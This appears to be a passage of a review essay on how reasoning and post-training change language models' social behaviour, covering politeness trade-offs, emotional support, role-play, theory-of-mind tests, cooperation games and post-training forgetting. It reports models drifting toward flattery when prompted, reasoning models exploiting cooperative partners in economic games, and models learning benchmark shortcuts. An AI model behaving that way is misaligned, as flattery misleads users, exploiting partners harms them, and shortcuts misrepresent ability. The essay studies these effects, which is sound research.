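U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

- information = ln(probability that the listener guesses the cake's true quality)
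- kindness = the quality that the listener expects after hearing the phrase
- appearance = ln(probability that the listener sees the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The speaker doesn't always choose the phrase with the highest utility, but is more likely to choose a phrase the higher its utility:

probability of a phrase ∝ exp(α × U)

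A larger α makes the choice more consistent. (The original model also subtracts a cost for longer phrases.)

In an invented example, a cake deserves one star out of five, and the speaker wants to seem both honest and kind.

| Phrase | Chance that listener guesses one star | Stars listener expects | Chance that speaker seems honest and kind | U, balanced | U, information first | U, kindness first |
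| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.10 | −1.12 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.42 | −0.58 | 1.46 |
| "Amazing" | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.10 | −2.27 | −2.91 | 2.98 |

The balanced speaker has weights of 0.4 for information, 0.1 for kindness and 0.5 for appearance. For this speaker, "not amazing" has the highest utility of the three, at 0.4 × ln 0.40 + 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.5 × ln 0.60, or −0.42. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, "terrible" has the highest utility, and with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, "amazing" does. If α is 4, the balanced speaker says "not amazing" about 94% of the time, and the speaker who puts information first says "terrible" about 77% of the time.

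In the full model, the impression the speaker wants to make can also vary. It is represented by φ (phi), which runs from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people, who chose among eight phrases to describe someone's poem or other work. People used more negated phrases, such as "it wasn't terrible", about bad work when they had to be both informative and kind than when they had only one of those goals. The best-fitting weights for these choices were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearance, similar to those of the balanced speaker in the example. The data favoured the three-goal model over every simpler version by a factor of at least 50,000.

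### Informative by default

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave the same kind of scenario to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and fitted the same formula to their choices. When the models had no instruction about goals, φ was 0.23 higher in reasoning models at low effort, and 0.21 higher at medium effort, than in models that did not reason. Both gaps are larger than the one between groups of people in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, where φ was 0.36 for people with both goals and 0.49 for people who only had to be informative.

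The fitted weights are less consistent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models put significantly more weight on information, but only Anthropic's put significantly less on kindness. None of the three weights changed significantly in Google's models.

Prompting reversed the models' preference for information. When the instructions described an assistant that "wants to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback", φ fell sharply in all three companies' models. The shift was much larger than in people with the same goal, and the sharpest change came between no reasoning and low reasoning effort. Models told to be both informative and kind balanced the two more evenly. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) concludes that simple prompts can easily and drastically change the models' values.

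The models could still choose gentler phrases, which is good evidence that their preference for information is a default. But when prompted to make someone feel good, they came closer to flattery than to tact. They gave a high weight to appearing kind and low weights to both information and the listener's actual feelings, a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy.

The experiment doesn't establish that reasoning training caused the difference, because the models compared were separate releases that may differ in other ways. The models without reasoning were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, and the reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Low and medium effort in the same model gave nearly the same φ, so thinking for longer doesn't seem to make a model blunter. The models also gave single-letter answers to multiple-choice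 questions, which tests what they choose to convey but not how they write.

Preference training can have a similar effect without training on mathematics. Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of preference data. Both models gave information more weight after training on the set that favours truthfulness and following instructions than after training on the set that emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. Qwen gave information more weight than Llama with either set. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

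### Advice that nobody asked for

In a study of emotional support, Huang and colleagues had 49 models talk with a simulated person in distress and used a model judge to score the conversations on nine qualities. One was whether a model held back advice when that was the tactful response. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5, which reasons before answering, scored 2.44 points lower on this quality than GPT-4.1, which does not. Its average across all nine qualities was only 0.32 lower.

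Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, above what GPT-4.1 scored without that instruction. So GPT-5 could still listen without trying to solve the problem, but it no longer did so by default.

Thinking before the reply is probably not the cause of GPT-5's habit. When Huang and colleagues switched thinking on and off in 11 models, none became significantly worse at emotional support with thinking on. The average change was a gain of 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.57. Training is the likelier cause, but not necessarily reasoning training, because OpenAI changed many other things between the two models. The scores are also uncertain, since the judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's on a set of real support conversations.

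Instructions do not bring every model up to the same standard. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested personal advice to Muslim users on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a colleague who takes credit for others' work. Two model judges scored the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (truthful, merciful and good for the user) after the user had pushed back. GPT-5.5 rose from +0.28 to +0.87 when its prompt mentioned the user's faith and included a one-page guide to good counsel. With the same additions, Qwen3-235B rose from −0.48 to only +0.12. Most of GPT-5.5's shortfall came from its default behavior, but Kadous and Olsen attribute Qwen's remaining shortfall to a lack of ability. They did not compare models before and after reasoning training, so the cause of that weakness is unknown.

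### Playing a character

Style is harder to maintain in role-play, because the model has to keep up a voice that isn't its own. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, had 17 models play characters, both answering directly and reasoning step by step first. Reasoning tended to hurt performance on four of six benchmarks and improve it on the other two.

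| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Usual effect of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CroSS-MR | Identify a character's motive | Multiple choice | Worse |
| SocialBench | Answer questions about characters and recall conversations | Multiple choice and exact match | Worse |
| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter | Word overlap with a reference | Worse |
| CharacterEval | Reply in Chinese as one of 77 characters | Reward model | Worse |
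| RoleBench | Answer questions in character | Word overlap with a reference | Better |
| InCharacter | Answer a personality test in character | Model judge | Better |

To find out why reasoning hurt, Feng and colleagues sampled 50 cases per benchmark in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had done worse after reasoning. They think the model did worse because it had to reason and act at the same time, which took attention away from the role, and because its language drifted towards the structured, logical and formal style of its reasoning.

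Formal language is a plausible cause of stiff replies, but it can't explain all these results. CroSS-MR and most of SocialBench use multiple choice, so the character's voice hardly matters there. On the three benchmarks that score replies to questions or dialogue, reasoning usually hurt performance on two and helped on one. Feng and colleagues also based their explanation on the failures of one small model, and they don't report how often each problem occurred or whether successful replies had become more formal too.

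Feng and colleagues' own example shows how hard it is to judge style. GPT-4-Turbo, playing the pirate Jack Sparrow, was told that his boat had been stolen. Answering directly, it said the ship was only "temporarily misplaced". After reasoning, it said the ship had gone off on "a little adventure" and that he would steal her back. The researchers prefer the first reply, but neither is formal, and a reader could reasonably prefer the second.

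Models with reasoning training generally did poorly too, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were worse at role-play than the models they were fine-tuned from. This is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after test of reasoning training, but those models learned by SFT, so the result is as much evidence of harm from SFT as of harm from reasoning training.

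Reinforcement learning can also reward character directly. *Character-R1* (2026) and *CRPO* (2026) both train models to reason in role. *Character-R1* uses verifiable rewards designed for role-play, while *CRPO* scores the task and the style separately and reports better results than earlier methods. If these gains hold up, Feng and colleagues' findings are due more to what the models were trained on than to any conflict between reasoning and character.

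Spoken replies raise a similar problem, because worked steps that are easy to read can be tiresome to hear. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) reports that prompting a model for speakable answers reduced its accuracy only slightly, but that on hard questions the model still reverted to step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning the model on speakable answers made its answers easy to follow but its reasoning poor, so training for natural speech can also weaken reasoning. The paper proposes a separate step that turns the model's reasoning into speech.

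Developers of general chatbots also separate the thinking from the reply. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral ends the training of its reasoning models with preference training to improve their conversation. It removes the thinking before a reward model scores the replies, so the thinking can be as dry as the problem requires. Before that stage, Mistral had to change how its smallest model learned from reasoning examples, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning had made it wordy and repetitive.

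### Knowing what users want

A model could also seem cold because it misses what a user wants but hasn't said. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize such wishes, separately from how well they reply. A simulated user with a personal profile talked to each of 17 models for up to ten turns. At every turn, the model had to classify the user's stated wish, unstated wish and emotion, and then write a reply under a separate prompt. A model judge scored the replies.

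Google's Gemma 4 models were the only ones tested both with and without thinking. The table shows how their results changed when Gong and colleagues switched thinking on. The PersonaMem-v2 profiles are free text drawn from long conversations with users, while the Nemotron profiles list attributes such as age and occupation.

| Model | Profiles | Unstated wishes identified (%) | Empathy (0–100) | Natural style (0–100) |
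| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | PersonaMem-v2 | 30.4 → 77.0 | 69.5 → 68.7 | 88.7 → 86.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | PersonaMem-v2 | 27.8 → 77.5 | 66.7 → 70.5 | 87.1 → 89.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron | 33.5 → 41.9 | 72.3 → 72.2 | 87.9 → 88.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Nemotron | 28.2 → 48.5 | 73.5 → 71.5 | 89.3 → 90.6 |

With thinking on, the models identified far more unstated wishes in the PersonaMem-v2 conversations, but their replies scored about the same. Users reached their goal only slightly more often, in 90% of conversations rather than 85% with the larger model and 76% rather than 73% with the smaller. The models classified wishes and wrote replies in separate prompts, and the reply prompt didn't include the classification, which may be one reason the replies improved so little.

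The jump in understanding may come partly from how answers were scored. The larger model's accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 also rose from 16.8% to 76.0% for stated wishes and from 13.8% to 71.6% for emotions. The final scores are oddly close, given that these tasks have 12 and 15 possible answers and unstated wishes have 8. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored between 12.0% and 12.7% on all three. If models often returned labels that the scoring program couldn't read, and thinking fixed this, all three scores would rise together. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the gain to better reasoning about long profiles.

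*PerSo* (2026), a test based on real persuasion, found no comparable jump in Qwen 3.5. Thinking raised the 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy at reading emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%. But all three sizes became slightly worse at recognising intentions, and the 35-billion-parameter model fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. Thinking therefore doesn't reliably help a model understand what a user wants.

The flat empathy scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Gong and colleagues used a different judge on 46 of the dialogues, average empathy scores for individual models shifted by between −61 and +31 points. No change in the table is nearly that large, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss of warmth. Still, Huang and colleagues also found no clear effect of thinking on emotional support, using different models and a different judge. Together, the two results make it unlikely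 that thinking by itself makes replies much colder.

### When users can see the thinking

Many chatbots show some of their thinking, which can affect how warm they seem even if the reply stays the same. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. As its thinking, the chatbot first showed one group a statement that it aimed to be supportive and another a statement about its expertise, while a third group saw no thinking. GPT-4o wrote the advice for all three groups from the same prompt.

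| Visible thinking | Warmth (1–7) | Perceived empathy (0–100) | Understanding and trust (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 4.71 | 55.6 | 65.4 |
| Expertise | 4.22 | 52.2 | 71.6 |
| None | 4.01 | 45.8 | 61.7 |

Showing supportive thinking made the chatbot seem significantly warmer and more empathetic than showing no thinking, and showing thinking about expertise made people trust it more. The five-second wait doesn't seem to explain the difference in warmth, because the expertise group waited just as long but rated the chatbot only slightly warmer than the group that saw no thinking. Neither kind of thinking significantly changed how competent or respectful people found the chatbot, or how much they wanted to use it again.

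Some participants called the supportive thinking "patronizing" or "inauthentic". Others felt let down when ordinary advice followed the kind words.

These results are weak evidence about the thinking of actual reasoning models, because GPT-4o was asked to write each statement as one or two sentences about the chatbot's values, and the statements played no part in producing the advice. A real trace may analyse the user's troubles at length as a problem to solve, and a user who reads it could well find the chatbot colder. The experiment does show that ratings of warmth depend partly on what the interface displays, so a study that compares a chatbot with visible thinking to one without it may be measuring the effect of the display rather than of the reasoning.

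### Predicting people and talking with them

The largest study of how post-training affects the human-likeness of language models doesn't test conversation at all. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected written records of hundreds of psychology experiments in a dataset called Psych-201. It covers 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how well models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted each response:

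prediction error = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the person's actual response)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people correctly answer 80 to the question about the train's speed and 40% answer 72. A base model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 has an error of 0.67. A reasoning model that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an error of 1.23. The reasoning model is more useful to someone who wants the right answer but worse at predicting what people will say.

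Base models made better predictions than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d). It averaged 0.14 for reasoning models, 0.11 for models with instruction training and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three averages are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

Overconfidence, as in the train example, is only part of the reason. Both models in the example give 80 the highest probability, so both would correctly predict the answers of 60% of people. If post-training only made models more confident, the share of answers they predict correctly would not fall, but Binz and colleagues found that it did.

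The gaps were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's habits and biases from human text, and that post-training replaces some of these with preferred or correct answers. Consistent with this explanation, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models did almost perfectly where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two differ.

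This doesn't mean that base models are better to talk to. A model does well on Psych-201 mostly by giving the response that a participant gave, and a considerate reply is often different. A good doctor, for example, doesn't answer a worried patient as another worried patient would. Predicting people can still help in conversation, for instance by letting a model foresee that a remark will hurt or an explanation will confuse someone.

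The study also gives little reason to blame reasoning training in particular. Instruction-trained models also trail base models, and the gap is only 0.03 larger for reasoning models. The two groups also overlap in their training. For example, Olmo 3's Instruct version was built from its Think version. Instruction training already shifts a model from predicting what people write towards giving answers that users prefer, so much of the change may have happened before any training on mathematics.

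The overlap could also hide an effect of reasoning training. In Alibaba's instruction-trained models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The largest increase came with Qwen3, whose post-training included a stage of RL on reasoning. Other parts of the training also changed, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning training widened the gap.

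Thinking before answering seems to make little difference to how accurately models predict people's answers. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions, and switching thinking on changed their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It also made one of them, Qwen 3, take 21 times as long for each prediction.

Post-training can also make models better at predicting people's responses. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model post-trained on data from psychology experiments. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted responses better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28, twice the size of the loss in reasoning models.

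## Reading other minds and cooperating

A model needs theory of mind to foresee that a remark will hurt. In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Someone who answers "the box" has confused Sally's belief with the marble's actual location.

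Researchers make the test harder by nesting beliefs. "Where is the marble?" is a zeroth-order question, "Where does Sally think it is?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second-order. Each has one right answer, which a reader can work out by listing who saw what. If reasoning training helps with any part of conversation, it should help here. Binz and colleagues found post-trained models slightly worse than base models at predicting what people do in experiments, but that is a broader skill.

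### Nested beliefs

Reasoning models nevertheless have no consistent advantage. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of questions. HiToM uses formulaic stories in which characters move an object and may deceive each other. Its questions go up to fourth order, with 15 possible answers. ToMATO's questions are about what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, up to second order. ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state but only to first order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

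| Without reasoning → with reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

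Reasoning was associated with better scores in every comparison on ToMBench and worse scores in every comparison on ToMATO, while results on HiToM were mixed. Only the two Qwen3 rows isolate the effect of thinking. In the other three rows, training could also explain the difference in scores.

The largest losses came on deeply nested questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.8% of HiToM's zeroth-order questions correctly but only 19.6% of the fourth-order ones, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of R1's wrong answers were very long, most commonly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts complex social reasoning.

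Truncation could produce the same pattern. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters. Many of the long wrong answers may have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off. They take this as evidence that moderate thinking works best, but we would also expect the score to rise if the model had been running out of tokens. The same doubt applies to another remedy, which cut the thinking short after repeated uses of "wait" and raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score from 57.1% to 70.1%.

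The 15 answer options also caused problems. Without them, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off did slightly worse. The researchers found that reasoning models often tried to justify one of the options instead of following the story. Working through 15 options uses up tokens, so truncation may have contributed here too.

The losses on ToMATO are smaller but harder to explain away, because changing the effort setting of OpenAI's models made almost no difference there. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's average over five kinds of mental state by 8.8 points on second-order questions and 2.3 points on first-order ones.

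### Familiar stories with a twist

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take a more favourable view of thinking in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and ran Claude with thinking both on and off. Claude made no mistakes on the classic Sally-Anne stories in either mode, so those stories can't show whether thinking helps.

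The researchers also wrote new stories with small changes of the kind that had confused GPT-3. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself.

On 14 questions about such stories, Claude scored 10 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. The other three models, which all reason before answering, scored between 9 and 9.5. Claude's three-point gap comes entirely from six questions on which it earned half marks with thinking off, because its explanation was nearly right or it corrected itself afterwards. This fits the researchers' conclusion that thinking makes a model use an existing ability more reliably rather than adding a new one. With only 14 questions, though, a couple of different answers would change the result.

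Thinking didn't help when the change removed the false belief. If Anne's box were made of glass, for example, Sally would see the marble as soon as she came back. De Haan and colleagues tested models on a similar story about a flower in an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned at least half marks. In another story, the flower sat in plain view on top of a suitcase, and every model failed. Claude's thinking trace contained the phrase "classic false belief task", so the model had matched the story to the familiar plot and missed the detail that changed the answer.

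Benchmark scores that the researchers took from earlier work point to the same weakness. One set of questions tests false beliefs and also true ones, as Sally's would be if she had stayed and watched Anne move the marble. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 65.5% to 28.5%, so the average stayed at 64.0%. The extra reasoning had mostly made the model more likely to answer that people are mistaken. More effort raised the true-belief score of OpenAI's o1, however, from 37.0% to 49.0%.

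The clearest gain was on FANToM, a test built on conversations that characters join and leave. Under its strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4o did this for 11.1% of conversations, DeepSeek-R1 for 37.9% and o1-preview for 44.4%, although o3-mini never exceeded 1.9%.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from what they tested. Thinking seems to help a model avoid a hasty answer to a simple question with misleading wording. Gong and colleagues found their largest losses on long puzzles, which the model may not have finished. Neither study tested the same model before and after reasoning training, so neither can show that this training damaged theory of mind.

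### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

Developers could also train theory of mind directly, since a program can check answers such as "basket". Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used RL with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and trained seven versions of the model on different combinations of three tests.

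The version trained on two-choice questions from FANToM improved from 27.0% to 91.5% on such questions. But its score fell from 43.0% to 40.9% when it had to list all the characters who knew a certain fact in a FANToM conversation. On OpenToM, a test that none of the seven versions had trained on, it scored 59.9%, up from 59.2% before training. The best version scored only 61.8%.

The results on HiToM are stranger. The table shows accuracy by order of question.

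| Training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Order 4 only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

Both trained versions did better on more deeply nested questions, although a model that tracked what each character believed should do worse on them. The version trained only on fourth-order questions lost almost half its accuracy on the simplest kind. Sarangi and Salam infer that the models had learned patterns in the formulaic stories that give away the answer.

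*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a shortcut can look like. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, leaving fourth-order questions out of the training. The smallest model still improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on those questions. In one published example, it gave the correct answer after a thinking trace that consisted only of "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

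A 7-billion-parameter model kept writing reasoning traces that tracked what each character knew. When the researchers gave these traces to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it still reached 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. The traces therefore contained useful information about the characters' beliefs. Yet supervised fine-tuning on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, so a high score on these tests doesn't require explicit reasoning about beliefs.

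Lu and colleagues found that the gains carried over to some other tests. After RL, the standard 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, which it hadn't trained on. But ToMi also uses formulaic stories about moved objects, while OpenToM's stories are longer and more natural. Both groups rewarded a single correct answer, which is much narrower than rewarding a model for, say, improving a simulated user's mood.

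The effect on mathematics scores supports the view that the training method matters more than the subject. RL on these stories barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems (92.0% before and 91.6% after), but after SFT, scores fell close to zero. The SFT examples contained only short answers, so the models may have stopped working through problems rather than forgotten how. Even so, the scores fell after training that contained no mathematics.

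### Why giving nothing can pay

A model can understand other people well and still exploit them, so researchers test cooperation separately. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a common project. The game doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among the four players. The table shows how many points a player ends up with.

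| Other players who contribute | If the player contributes | If the player keeps its points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player is 50 points better off keeping its points, whatever the others do. But if all four keep theirs, each ends up with 100 points, half of what they would have if everyone contributed.

The prompt didn't tell the models whether to prioritize their own points or the group's, so a fall in cooperation may reflect a different preference rather than a lost skill.

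Li and Shirado used two other cooperation games. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, which the game doubles. The table shows the average share of points given in the dictator game and the percentage of 100 trials in which the model cooperated in the other two games.

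| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Models that reasoned cooperated less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. OpenAI's and Google's non-reasoning models almost always cooperated, while their reasoning models rarely did. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, was already uncooperative in two of the games. Claude, the only model in the table tested with thinking on and off, barely changed except in the dictator game.

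However, thinking can have a large effect on its own. When the researchers made GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, with no change to its weights. In one five-step example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's instructions hadn't asked for self-interest, so the model added that goal itself.

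The other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish unfairness. In one, the model sees one player take points from another and can give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 (100% compared with 95%). Across the three games, reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment.

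### Playing more than once

When the same players meet again, keeping everything may no longer be the best plan even for a selfish player, because the others can respond. Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to count only the gains from cooperation, since a group that always contributed would gain 4,000 points.

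In groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on and o1 gave somewhat more. Cooperation started at about 57% and settled below 50%. In these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

This is better evidence of poor social judgement than the single games, because even the members of the o1 groups ended up poorer. But the players were told that future interactions were uncertain, so they couldn't know that cooperating early would earn them more later.

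Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their seven-player game for 15 rounds. In each round, players first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The researchers counted any player who contributed 5 tokens or fewer as a free rider.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders (%) | Tokens earned per round |
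| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.5 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3 | 39.83 |

All four models without reasoning training contributed more than any reasoning model. In the experiment that inspired the game, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's average. But people mostly enforced cooperation by punishing, while all the models preferred to reward.

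The table doesn't support the idea that a model becomes more selfish the longer it thinks. The more effort o3-mini used, the more it contributed. At high effort it still earned the least of all, probably because of punishment. With everyone's extra 20 tokens for sanctions included, a player in a group without punishment should earn about 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. GPT-4o's earnings fit this formula almost exactly, but o3-mini at high effort earned about 10 tokens less than the formula predicts. (That result and o1-preview's come from single runs.)

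DeepSeek-V3's cooperation depended heavily on the game, so no single game can establish how cooperative a model is in general. It contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's single games, but here it gave more than 14 of its 20 tokens on average and never free-rode.

The models' stated reasons also point to preference rather than lost skill. When it joined the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. It behaved in much the same way when the researchers presented the game as a story, so the original prompt's resemblance to a mathematics exercise doesn't fully explain the behavior. Over 15 rounds, however, the strategy worked badly. The o1-mini groups earned slightly less than the 40 tokens per round they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

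The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so these cooperation rates may not apply to current models. Both studies also mostly compare separately released models, which differ in more than reasoning training.

### Training a model to be selfish

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans provide direct evidence that RL can change a model's social preferences. They rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to stop cooperating. This kind of reward favours exploitation. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, for example, a player whose opponent always gives earns 200 points a round by giving too and 300 by keeping its own points.

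The trained model was also more selfish and individualistic than the original on three tests that weren't part of its training: the dictator game, a narcissism questionnaire, and a measure of how someone weighs their own gains against other people's.

Jiao and colleagues rewarded selfish choices, and the model generalised from one kind of selfishness to others. This doesn't show that training on mathematics has the same effect, because a mathematics problem has no second player to exploit, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model is generous or selfish.

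Mathematics training could still affect cooperation indirectly, by teaching a model to treat any situation involving numbers as a maximisation problem. To test this, researchers could have a model play these games before and after RL on mathematics alone. They would also need to tell some copies to maximise the group's earnings. If only the copies without that instruction cooperated less after training, then training would have changed the model's default behaviour but not its ability to cooperate.

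Other kinds of post-training can also affect cooperation. *Coopshift* (2026) tested 21 model versions, from seven families and different stages of training, in seven games. When the models could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by an average of about 8 percentage points in versions that had been through SFT and about 11 in the final aligned versions. These comparisons cover whole stages of post-training, so they can't isolate the effect of mathematics or code. They suggest that some of the selfishness in reasoning models may come from training that chat models also receive.

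## Cultural knowledge and sensitivity

To deal well with people, a model also needs to know their customs. That knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a model can lose some of them without its average score changing. For example, if training makes a model forget how Koreans address their elders but teaches it how Peruvians greet guests, its average may stay the same even though a Korean user gets worse answers.

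### Counting forgotten answers one by one

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, before and after a stage of training. They used two counts:

forgetting = share of questions answered correctly before and wrongly after

gain = share of questions answered wrongly before and correctly after

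If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have forgotten the answers to 10% of the questions and gained none, or forgotten 15% and gained 5%.

Some of these changes are only luck, because a model that guesses may be right the first time and wrong the second. To correct for this, the researchers subtract:

forgetting expected by chance = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

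Here k is the number of options. With four options there should be three wrong guesses for every lucky one, so 20% wrong answers imply lucky guesses on about 6.7% of the questions. Multiplying by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%. If the model gained nothing, corrected forgetting is 10 − 2 = 8%. (The paper's text says about 6%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

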